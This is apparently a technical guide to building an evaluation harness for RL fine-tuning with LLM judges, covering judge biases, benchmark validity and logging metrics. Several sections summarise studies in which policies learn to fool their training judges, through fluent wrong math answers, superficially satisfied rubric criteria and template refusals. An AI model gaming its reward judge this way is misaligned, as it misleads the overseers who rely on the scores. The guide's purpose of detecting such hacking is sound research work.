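A judge's verdict sometimes reverses when the two responses swap order, and a very high share of reversals should disqualify the judge. If each verdict is independently wrong with probability e, the two verdicts conflict with probability 2e(1 − e), which can't exceed 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports reversals on 55.4% of pairs across four families of older open models and on 78.8% for Gemma 2, rates at which most verdicts reflect position.

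Counting reversals as ties discards some correct verdicts. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points on a benchmark where one answer was clearly better. Zarei and colleagues cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65% by both allowing the judge to declare a tie and having it reflect on each criterion before deciding. They measured consistency but not agreement with people, so a team should check that the extra ties are sensible.

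Calling the judge once per prompt, with the responses in random order, takes fewer calls than judging both orders. The expected win rate is the same, but individual verdicts are noisier, and a single call can't show whether swapping the order would reverse the verdict.

### Length and formatting

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality justifies. In Zarei and colleagues' comparisons, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs that had a winner, although the average difference in length was only 13 or 14 words. When the researchers made the models rewrite their summaries to a fixed length, that share fell to 57%. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts for any of their 21 judges. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, so neither result can replace a measurement on the team's own prompts.

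People often prefer longer answers too. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, compared judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. On hard prompts, always picking the longer answer matched the human choice 59.8% of the time. This was better than five of the reward models, and the best panel of language models reached only 68.6%. It is therefore useful to measure how much more the judge favors length than people do. *Judging the Judges* made this comparison for formatting. Human annotators chose the answer with markdown, such as headings and bullet points, in 57% of pairs, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97%.

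Rewriting answers to a fixed length would mean evaluating something the policy didn't write, so a harness should adjust the statistics instead. A simple approach is to fit

log-odds of a win = a + b · log(length of new answer / length of reference response)

across the held-out prompts. When the lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero and the estimated win rate is 1/(1 + e^−a). If the raw win rate is 64% and a = 0.12, the length-controlled win rate is 53%, so most of the apparent gain goes with length.

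Adjusting the win rate for length reduces the judge's bias toward longer answers, but it can also remove real improvement, because some answers need to be longer. The adjustment is also unreliable if nearly every new answer is much longer than its reference response. The harness should report both the raw and adjusted win rates, and people should read a sample of answers when the two diverge.

### Self-preference

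Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, and family preference is its tendency to favor answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues measured family preference with 9,312 judgments in which no judge scored its own answers. Judges supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than the other judges did.

Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points when their verdicts were compared with other judges' verdicts on that family's answers. Measuring only how much each judge preferred its own family's answers to everyone else's made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look unbiased. That measure is misleading because a Qwen judge may prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better.

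The direction of self-preference bias varies between models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that eight models favored their own answers, nine disfavored them and three were close to neutral. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studied medical answers, found that hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a detailed rubric doesn't solve the problem either.

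In a harness, the new answer and the reference response both come from versions of the same policy, so a constant bonus for the policy's family would mostly cancel out. It would not cancel out if it grew during training. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave more support to text they could predict more easily, and that this predictability statistically accounted for 61% of the family effect. If the training judge and the evaluation judge are related, the policy may learn a style that both favor. Using an evaluation judge from a different family than both the policy and the training judge reduces this risk. Scoring a few checkpoints with a judge from yet another family then shows whether the trend depends on the choice of judge.

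With enough human labels, a team can also correct several biases at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence until it matches human preferences within groups defined by position, length and model family. But a correction fitted on answers from early in training may not suit a later checkpoint.

### What to freeze

A change in the judge halfway through a run can look like a change in the policy. Before the first checkpoint, the team should fix and record:

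- **The model version.** For a commercial model this means a dated version, because a name such as "latest" may point to a new model next month. For an open model, record a hash of the weights and the numerical precision.
- **The prompt.** This includes the rubric, any examples, the order of the parts and the rule for shortening long answers.
- **The sampling settings.** These are the temperature, the output limit and the reasoning effort, if the model has such a setting.
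- **The parser.** This is the code that turns the judge's text into a verdict.
- **The rule for invalid outputs.** It covers refusals, unfinished replies and text that the parser can't read.

Rewording a judge's policy can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote safety policies in ways that human annotators confirmed preserved their meaning. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes seen when the same prompt was repeated. Moving the exceptions to a different place in the policy had the largest effect on three of the four main judges. For a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, the rewrites changed no more verdicts than repeating the prompt did.

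Temperature controls how random the judge's output is. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Zero is the sensible default, though it doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Zarei and colleagues still saw verdicts change between identical calls to two reasoning models. Scoring one checkpoint three times before the run shows how much of this noise to expect.

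Invalid judge outputs can distort the win rate if they are more common for some kinds of answers. Weng and colleagues allowed up to two retries, yet parsing failures still reduced one judge's usable sample from 300 items to 245. A reasonable rule is to retry twice with the same prompt, then mark the verdict as missing and report how many are missing. The team can also calculate the win rate twice, counting every missing verdict first as a loss and then as a win. With 40 missing verdicts out of 1,000, the two results differ by four percentage points, which is large compared with the changes the harness is meant to detect. The team should set a maximum failure rate in advance, above which it won't use the judge.

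If the provider withdraws the judge model, the team should rescore all the saved answers with its replacement, because adding the new judge's scores to the old curve would mix two different measurements.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Benchmarks usually measure how often a judge prefers the answer labeled as better. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several correct answers. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

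Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict how well reward models work in best-of-16 sampling and PPO. For best-of-16 sampling, the scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks. For PPO, which they tested with 17 reward models, very low scores gave some warning of poor results, but suitable models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the best-scoring models did badly because they didn't match the policy or the training prompts.

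In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine different reward models, then collected 12,190 human votes on the resulting policies. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences best predicted its policy's score, and accuracy on its worst category of prompts was a better predictor than its average accuracy. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies.

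Part of the problem is benchmark design. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 reward models on mathematics, where they could check the answers. They measured overoptimization as

γ = (area between the proxy and true reward curves) / (area under the true reward curve),

where the curves show reward against the square root of the KL divergence. A γ of zero means that the proxy tracks true quality exactly. Measuring γ for one reward model took more than 500,000 model calls, so the researchers looked for a cheaper test that would predict it.

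Kim and colleagues tried 16 designs. One copied the original RewardBench by pairing human solutions with wrong answers from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. It explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in γ. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could score well by relying on style or length. A design with three correct and three wrong answers from a variety of models explained 84% to 94% of the variation. But the designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting the quality of policies trained with PPO, so they advise against treating γ as a goal in itself.

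Even with good labels, a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts the policy's result. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reward models as both the proxy and the ground truth, as Gao and colleagues had. The correlation between accuracy and the policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Accuracy became a better predictor when the test included more answers per prompt.

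These studies all test whether a model will make a good training judge. An evaluation judge needs a different skill, which is ranking checkpoints correctly. In Frick and colleagues' tests, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with people on only 56.6% of individual hard prompts, the lowest figure of any judge. Yet its ranking of 20 models correlated at 0.95 with the human ranking, because errors on individual prompts can cancel out in an average. This result may not fully apply to checkpoints from one run, which are much more alike than 20 different models. A benchmark is useful for eliminating weak candidates, but the final choice should depend on agreement with human labels on the policy's own answers.

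### Twelve policy-judge pairings

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested how the choice of training judge affects reward hacking. How quickly and how far a policy learns to fool its judge could plausibly depend on the judge's own ability to recognize wrong answers or on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Wang separated these two explanations by training two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against several judges each.

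The task was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with known answers. Both policies trained first on 2,000 worked solutions, then with GRPO for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty. The judge was given the problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and assessed whether the final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No". There were 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each.

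Wang measured each judge's discrimination by its AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The depth of hacking is the "fooled fraction":

h = (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀),

where F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and F₀ is that share before training. A judge that went from accepting 20% of wrong answers to accepting 60% would have h = 0.5. The table shows seven of the pairings. Acceptance and accuracy are for 200 held-out problems, before training and at step 150, and the fooled fraction is an average over steps 101 to 150 of training.

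| Training judge | Policy | Initial AUC | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
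| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. Average held-out accuracy never rose by more than four points in any of the 12 pairings, and with only 200 problems, a gain that small could be due to chance.

The wrong answers that the judge accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one accepted by the Qwen2.5 7B judge, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. In nearly every pairing, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so a check for growing length would have missed the problem.

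Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 pairings, which could easily have been mistaken for learning. The training samples used temperature 1, while the held-out test always took the most likely next token. Wang examined four pairings at step 50 and found that the policy's random samples had mostly become more like the answers that were already most likely. For the 1.5B policy with the Qwen2.5 3B judge, accuracy rose by 23 points at temperature 1. It rose by only 3.5 points when the policy always took the most likely token, which is too small a change to distinguish from zero. Users who sample at temperature 1 would still get more correct answers at step 50, so a harness should use the same sampling settings as the planned product.

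To test whether the judges caused the flat accuracy, Wang repeated the training with the known answers as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) and the 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9). The larger policy's earlier lack of improvement therefore came from using a judge as the reward. The short training recipe may not have been able to improve the smaller policy's accuracy with any reward. This control had only two runs per policy.

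Judges with better discrimination were fooled less. Across the 12 pairings, the Spearman rank correlation between initial AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Larger judges also did better within each family, but size was a poor guide across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

The evidence on capability gaps is less conclusive. The 0.5B policy reached the halfway point against the 3B Qwen judge 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy did against the 7B one. If a larger gap protected the judge, the 0.5B policy should have taken longer. But 12 pairings are too few to distinguish the two explanations statistically, and the reported intervals are too narrow because the pairings share policies and judges.

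The experiment covered one task, one judge prompt and small models, and the judges answered without reasoning first. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about supervising a more capable model. Wang chose some of the measures, including the fooled fraction's time window, after seeing early results. The original scoring code required a particular answer format, which some policies stopped using, so it marked correct answers as wrong. Wang had saved the answers and could rescore them with revised code. In a later check of 300 answers that the revised code had marked wrong, 5.7% were correct.

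A harness should measure each candidate judge's AUC on the starting policy's own answers, using problems with known solutions or human labels. Wang also tested whether wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges would fool Llama 3.2 3B, a judge from another family that had not been used in the Qwen-judge runs. Answers that had fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B judges fooled it more, with fractions of 0.07 to 0.36, although the figures for the 7B judge include some correct answers that the scoring code had misread.

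## Running the loop and choosing what to log

At each evaluated checkpoint, the harness generates an answer to every held-out prompt, has both judges score it, and saves everything. The loop is short:

```
for checkpoint in new_checkpoints:
    policy = load(checkpoint)

    for prompt in held_out_prompts:
        answer = generate(policy, prompt, fixed_decoding_settings)
        save(checkpoint, prompt, answer, versions)

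    for prompt, answer in saved_answers(checkpoint):
        reference = reference_responses[prompt]
        save(training_judge(prompt, answer), versions)
        save(evaluation_judge(prompt, answer, reference), versions)
        save(evaluation_judge(prompt, reference, answer), versions)

    metrics = aggregate(saved_rows(checkpoint))
    compare(metrics, previous_checkpoint)    # prompt by prompt
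```

The decoding settings, such as the temperature, token limit and system prompt, should match the planned product and stay the same for every checkpoint. Generation and judging run in separate loops so that the harness doesn't have to generate the answers again when a judge call fails. The training judge needs to score the reference responses once, before the run.

Each saved row should contain the full prompt, answer and reference response, the order of the two responses in the judge's prompt, and the judge's complete output as well as the parsed verdict. It should also record the token counts, whether the answer ended by itself or hit the token limit, and the versions of the policy, judges, instructions and code. At 10 kilobytes of text per prompt, 500 prompts take up 5 megabytes per checkpoint. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter policy take up about 16 gigabytes, so a team that runs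 short of disk space should delete old weights and keep the answers. Because the answers had been saved, *Rubric Dropout* could remove leaked prompts and Haosen Wang could repair faulty scoring code without training again.

A good first test is to run the loop on the starting policy with newly sampled answers. The reference responses come from the same model with the same settings, so the win rate should be close to 50%. With 500 prompts, it should fall between about 45.6% and 54.4% in 19 tests out of 20. A result far outside that range usually means a bug, such as a different system prompt or token limit for the two sets of answers.

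### Cost and frequency

Suppose the evaluation judge compares answers to 500 prompts in both orders, which takes 1,000 calls. Each call uses 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Input tokens cost $3 per million and output tokens cost $15 per million, the prices of the stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout*.

input: 1,000 × 1,500 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $4.50

output: 1,000 × 100 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $1.50

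Each checkpoint therefore costs $6. The table shows the cost per checkpoint for different setups, and the total over 600 training steps with an evaluation every 20 steps.

| Setup | Per checkpoint | 30 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $6.00 | $180 |
| One order per prompt, chosen at random | $3.00 | $90 |
| 1,000 prompts | $12.00 | $360 |
| 1,000 output tokens per call, for a judge that reasons first | $19.50 | $585 |
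| A cheap judge, at $0.15 and $0.60 per million tokens | $0.29 | $9 |

Output length matters most for judges that reason at length or explain their verdict on every rubric criterion. A training step with 32 prompts and 16 answers to each already produces 512 answers, so generating one answer to each of 500 evaluation prompts every 20 steps adds only about 5% to the generation work.

These prices are also why teams seldom use the stronger judge to supply the reward. With 64 prompts per step and 16 answers to each, the training judge makes 1,024 calls per step. Over 600 steps, those calls would cost about $3,700 at the stronger judge's prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens, compared with about $175 at the cheap judge's prices.

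Evaluating every 20 steps, as the *Rubric Dropout* team did, is a reasonable default. Even spacing works well because, in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the square root of the KL divergence grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A team on a small budget can save answers every 20 steps and judge only every second set. If two judged checkpoints differ sharply, the team can judge the skipped set between them.

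A slow decline is hard to see even with frequent evaluation. With 500 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints, the interval for a difference in win rate is ±4.4 points. In *Rubric Dropout*'s science run, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points over about 400 steps, or roughly one point per evaluation. A win rate that fell at this pace would look flat from one checkpoint to the next, so the harness should also compare each checkpoint with one from about 100 steps earlier. Comparisons with the previous checkpoint are still useful for catching sudden failures, such as a change that breaks the prompt format.

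### Keeping the loop apart from the trainer

Training shouldn't wait for a judge's API. The trainer can save checkpoints to disk while a second process, with its own GPU, loads and evaluates them. If the judge's provider has an outage, training continues and the second process evaluates the saved checkpoints later. It should start with the newest checkpoint, because the team may still be able to act on that result. Separating the processes also reduces the risk that an evaluation score ends up in the reward by mistake.

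The evaluation process needs a fixed inference engine, the software that generates text from the model's weights. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for TRL's GRPO implementation, warns that an inference engine and the training code can produce different outputs from the same weights because of differences in numerical precision. TRL can generate training answers with the vLLM engine, either inside the training process or on a separate server. Since that server's weights change during training, the harness should load each saved checkpoint into its own copy of vLLM and use the same engine version and precision for the reference responses.

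TRL used to include a ready-made tool for measuring win rates, called WinRateCallback. In September 2025, Hugging Face's *Callbacks* listed it among the library's main callbacks, which are pieces of code that the trainer runs at set points during training. By December, Hugging Face's *WinRateCallback* showed it under `trl.experimental`. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, which announced a major release in March 2026, presents the stable and experimental parts of the library as having different guarantees. According to Hugging Face's *Experimental*, experimental code can change or disappear in any release without warning. By September 2026, Hugging Face's *Callbacks* no longer listed WinRateCallback. A team that still wants to use it should check that its installed version includes the callback, and then stay on that version.

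WinRateCallback covers only part of what a harness needs. It generates answers to the evaluation prompts and has a judge compare them with answers from the starting model, or from the trainer's reference model if there is one. It then logs the result as `eval_win_rate`. By default it shuffles the order of the two answers, but it doesn't have the judge compare them in both orders.

TRL still lists two callbacks that are useful here. LogCompletionsCallback saves the policy's answers to a logging service at regular intervals. WeaveCallback also applies scoring functions that the team supplies, and records the scores. Each function receives only a prompt and an answer, so a function that calculates a win rate has to look up the reference response itself. Both callbacks run inside the trainer, so a slow judge would hold up training. They are convenient for small runs and for reading samples, but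 a separate script is better for long runs.

### Scores from the two judges

The harness should log the average training reward for the current batch at every step, because it shows whether the optimizer is working. The spread of the scores is also worth logging, because GRPO learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. TRL reports the share of samples whose whole group received the same score. If this share approaches 100%, the policy can learn almost nothing more from the training judge, whether or not its answers are good.

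The main measure of quality is the held-out win rate:

win rate = (wins + ½ · ties) / prompts with valid verdicts.

The win rate measures improvement over the starting policy, so it loses sensitivity as the policy improves. Once the policy wins on 95% of prompts, further progress can add only five percentage points. The team can then add a second set of reference responses from a later checkpoint, as long as it keeps reporting the original win rate.

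The judge gap requires more care, because a reward model's score and a win rate have different units. The simplest solution is to turn the training judge's scores into a win rate too. If the training judge scores the new answer above the reference response, that counts as a win. Then

judge gap = training judge's win rate − evaluation judge's win rate,

with both calculated on the same answers. If the training judge prefers the new answer on 85% of prompts and the evaluation judge on 62%, the gap is 23 points.

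A gap can appear even when the judges agree. Suppose both judges would prefer the new answer on 85% of prompts, but the evaluation judge's verdict reverses on 20% of prompts when the order of the answers changes. Counting those reversals as ties lowers its win rate to 78% and creates a gap of seven points. Changes in the gap are therefore more informative than its size. The training judge's win rate can't exceed 100%, so once it gets close, the gap can widen only if the evaluation judge's win rate falls, even if the training judge's scores continue to climb.

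*Rubric Dropout* gives a clear example of a widening gap in a training run that did not use the paper's proposed remedy of randomly removing rubric criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, each with its own rubric, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, the policy answered the 1,000 prompts in HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

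In this run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The two scores rose together at first, but then the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On the training prompts, the average reward over the last 200 steps was 98%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen to about 46% by step 600.

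These results can't come from Claude simply being stricter than GPT-4o-mini by a fixed amount, because the two curves would then rise and fall together. The scores alone can't rule out that Claude, the stronger judge, became less accurate as the policy's style changed. But the researchers found other evidence of real decline in the answers, which late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Each main result comes from a single training run, so the peak may come at a different step even in a repeat of the same experiment.

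To locate the disagreement, the researchers also calculated an overclaim fraction:

overclaim fraction = criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects / all criteria.

The opposite error is an underclaim, where the training judge rejects a criterion that the stronger judge accepts. At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of criteria and Claude accepted 48.7%. Claude rejected nearly half of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted, so the overclaim fraction was 41.5% of all criteria counted. The underclaim fraction was 2.5%. These figures leave out criteria that deduct points, so they differ from the overall scores.

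The difference between the two acceptance rates always equals the overclaim fraction minus the underclaim fraction, which is 39 points here. If both fractions were 20%, the acceptance rates would be identical even though the judges disagreed on 40% of criteria. A harness with a rubric should log both fractions, overall and for each criterion, so that it can show which requirements the policy has learned to satisfy only superficially.

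### What the policy gets new credit for

The overclaim fraction includes errors that the training judge already made on the starting policy's answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) isolates what training adds by measuring errors among newly credited criteria.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each subject had two runs that differed only in the training judge. One used GPT-4o-mini and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 held-out prompts. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers using the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge.

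A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it at this checkpoint but rejected it at the previous one. It counts as an incorrect credit only if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits,

where each criterion has its weight from the rubric. If 40 equally weighted criteria are newly credited and the whole panel rejects 26 of them, the rate is 65%.

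| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

A judge's accuracy on the starting policy's answers can be a misleading guide to its accuracy during training. GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted only about 10% of the medical criteria before training, by the panel's majority verdict. Yet 39% of the new medical credits were already incorrect at the first evaluation. The two percentages have different denominators, but the second describes what the policy was earning reward for. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in the medical runs and rose by about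 25 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues also scored the medical runs on a HealthBench sample, using a judge from outside the panel. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B ended at 0.316, near its highest score. These results make it less likely that the rising exploitation rate was specific to the panel. But the study isn't fully independent of *Rubric Dropout*, since both come from Scale AI, train on RubricHub data, and use GPT-4o-mini as a training judge.

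The exploitation rate can rise without more incorrect credits. Suppose an early checkpoint gains 1,000 new credits, of which 390 are incorrect, and a late one gains 200, of which 130 are incorrect. The rate has risen from 39% to 65%, but mostly because genuine gains have fallen from 610 to 70, so a harness should log the counts as well as the rate. Random variation also affects the rate, because two sets of answers from the same checkpoint will meet slightly different criteria. A team can calculate the rate between two such sets to see how much of the measured rate comes from sampling.

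The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did. Some of the 15–28% of credits that the panel rejected in the runs with GPT-OSS-120B may therefore have been correct.

A language model sorted all 53,447 incorrect credits by cause. In 36%, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it had inferred something that the answer didn't state, and in 29% it had accepted a related but different point. These proportions hardly changed during training or between the two training judges, although GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many incorrect credits as the other. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones looks like a sensible first fix.

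A similar measure works without a rubric. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, who trained models on questions about images, used the newly rewarded failure rate. It includes only answers that earned a higher training reward than the starting model's answer to the same prompt, and gives the share of them that a stronger judge classified as reward hacking. In a harness, the equivalent is

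newly rewarded failure rate = prompts where the training judge prefers the new answer and the evaluation judge prefers the reference response / prompts where the training judge prefers the new answer.

If the training judge prefers the new answer on 400 of 500 prompts, and the evaluation judge prefers the reference response on 120 of those 400, the rate is 30%. This version needs no extra judge calls. Unlike the exploitation rate, it doesn't depend on the previous checkpoint, because the reference responses never change.

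When their rate exceeds the share of hacking among all answers, Yao and colleagues take it as proof that training creates new failures. This goes a little too far, since the starting model might have failed in the same way on the same prompts but received a lower reward. The harness version avoids this problem by requiring the evaluation judge to prefer the reference response.

### Measures from log-probabilities

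TRL's GRPO trainer logs the KL divergence only when the run has a KL penalty, and by default there is none. The harness can calculate it by passing the policy's answers through both the current checkpoint and the starting model. TRL's formula for each token is

ρ − log ρ − 1, where ρ = π₀(token) / π(token).

Here π₀ is the probability under the starting model and π the probability under the current policy. If a token's probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.5, then ρ = 0.5 and the token contributes 0.19. If its probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, then ρ = 2 and it contributes 0.31. The plain log ratio, log(π/π₀), gives 0.69 and −0.69 for these two cases. Both formulas have the same average over many samples from the policy, but TRL's is never negative and is usually less noisy.

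This average is valid only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution π in the formula. Answers sampled at temperature 0.7, or by always taking the most likely token, give a distorted estimate. If the planned product uses such settings, the harness needs a second, smaller set of answers sampled at temperature 1 to estimate the KL divergence.

Reports also differ in whether they average the KL divergence per token or sum it over the whole answer. A value of 0.02 nats per token is 8 nats for a 400-token answer and 16 nats for an 800-token one. Gao and colleagues' formulas use the total. Neither version measures quality, since two policies with the same KL divergence can be very different. KL divergence is mainly useful for comparing runs with different learning rates, where the number of steps would be misleading.

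Mahmoud and colleagues propose another measure that uses log-probabilities and needs no judge. If the rubric is in the prompt, the policy can simply follow it and usually writes much better answers by the rubric's standard. Training should teach it to write such answers without seeing the rubric. The self-internalization gap measures how close it has come:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each held-out prompt.
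2. Calculate each answer's average log-probability per token with the rubric still in the instructions.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same answer's average log-probability again.
4. Subtract the average from step 2 from the average in step 3, then average over all answers.

If an answer has an average log-probability of −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, its gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means answers written with the rubric have become almost as likely without it. If the gap stops moving toward zero, the policy has stopped learning the behavior the rubric describes, even if the training reward is still rising.

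In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, but any two curves that rise for most of a run will have a high correlation. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, the two peaks coincided for the policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters and were 75 steps apart for the one with 32 billion. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of all the main runs, so it was no use for deciding when to stop.

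The measure could also move toward zero if the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this by having the panel grade those answers in the two GPT-4o-mini runs. The quality of the answers stayed roughly constant and well above that of the policy's ordinary answers.

A team that trains with rubrics can easily add the self-internalization gap to its log, since it requires extra generation but no judge calls. It doesn't work with an ordinary reward model, which has no written criteria to put in the prompt. It also can't detect flaws in the rubric itself, and judges without the rubric often preferred the untrained model's answers even when the training judge was strong.

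### Changes in the answers

Some failures are easier to find by measuring the text than by using another judge. Length is the most obvious measure to start with. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the average answer became 4.1 times as long under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times as long under GPT-OSS-120B, so longer answers alone don't distinguish a failing run from a successful one. Shorter answers can be a problem too, as in Haosen Wang's experiment. The harness should log the median length and its ratio to the median length of the reference responses, separately for each stratum.

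The truncation rate is the share of answers that hit the token limit before they end. In *Rubric Dropout*'s science run, every answer late in training hit the limit. Average length stops rising at that point, so a flat length curve might look reassuring even though every answer is cut off. TRL logs the truncation rate and the average length of answers that ended naturally. That average can fall while answers are getting longer, because it leaves out the longest ones.

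Refusals should be counted separately for harmless and harmful prompts, because refusing harmful requests more often may be the goal of the training, while refusing harmless ones makes the product worse. One of the rewards in Yao and colleagues' experiments scored mainly the form of the output and strongly favored refusals. Their stronger judge classified 42.6% of the smallest model's answers as reward hacking on clear cases and 48.1% on borderline cases, where refusals were also more common. Yao and colleagues also counted template refusals, which they define as refusals of at most 20 tokens. A sudden rise in these is a strong sign that the policy gives the same safe answer regardless of the prompt. A search for standard phrases will miss evasive answers, so a language model should classify at least a sample of the answers.

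Diversity can fall when the policy settles on a template. The usual measure during training is entropy, which describes how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

entropy = average over positions of −Σ p(token) · log p(token).

Entropy is zero if the policy is always certain of the next token. In *Rubric Dropout*'s science experiments, it averaged 0.295 over the second half of the ordinary run, compared with 0.347 in a run that declined less. A difference this small is hard to interpret in a single run, and entropy normally falls as a policy becomes more confident. Entropy also doesn't directly measure whether answers to different prompts resemble each other.

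To measure repetition, the harness takes the first 200 tokens of every answer and divides the number of different four-word sequences by the total number of such sequences. It uses the same amount of text from each answer because longer texts repeat more sequences. If this share falls while the win rate rises, somebody should read 20 answers side by side. Shared headings are harmless if the content under them is specific to the question.

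The harness also needs to log how the evaluation judge behaves. It should count reversals between the two orders separately from the ties that the judge declares. It should also track invalid verdicts, which may become more common if answers grow too long for the judge's input limit or start to include formatting that the parser can't handle.

### The logging table

The harness should log the training reward at every step and the other metrics at every evaluated checkpoint. The overclaim fraction, exploitation rate and self-internalization gap apply only to runs with a rubric.

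| Metric | Calculation | Purpose | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Mean training-judge score on the batch | Shows whether the optimizer is working | Rises with exploitation as well as quality |
| Held-out win rate | (Wins + ½ ties) / valid prompts | Measures improvement over the starting policy | Inherits the evaluation judge's errors; saturates near 100% |
| Judge gap | Training judge's win rate − evaluation judge's win rate | Shows the two judges diverging | Errors that both judges share |
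| Overclaim and underclaim fractions | Criteria that only one of the two judges accepts / all criteria | Locate the disagreement | Include errors from before training |
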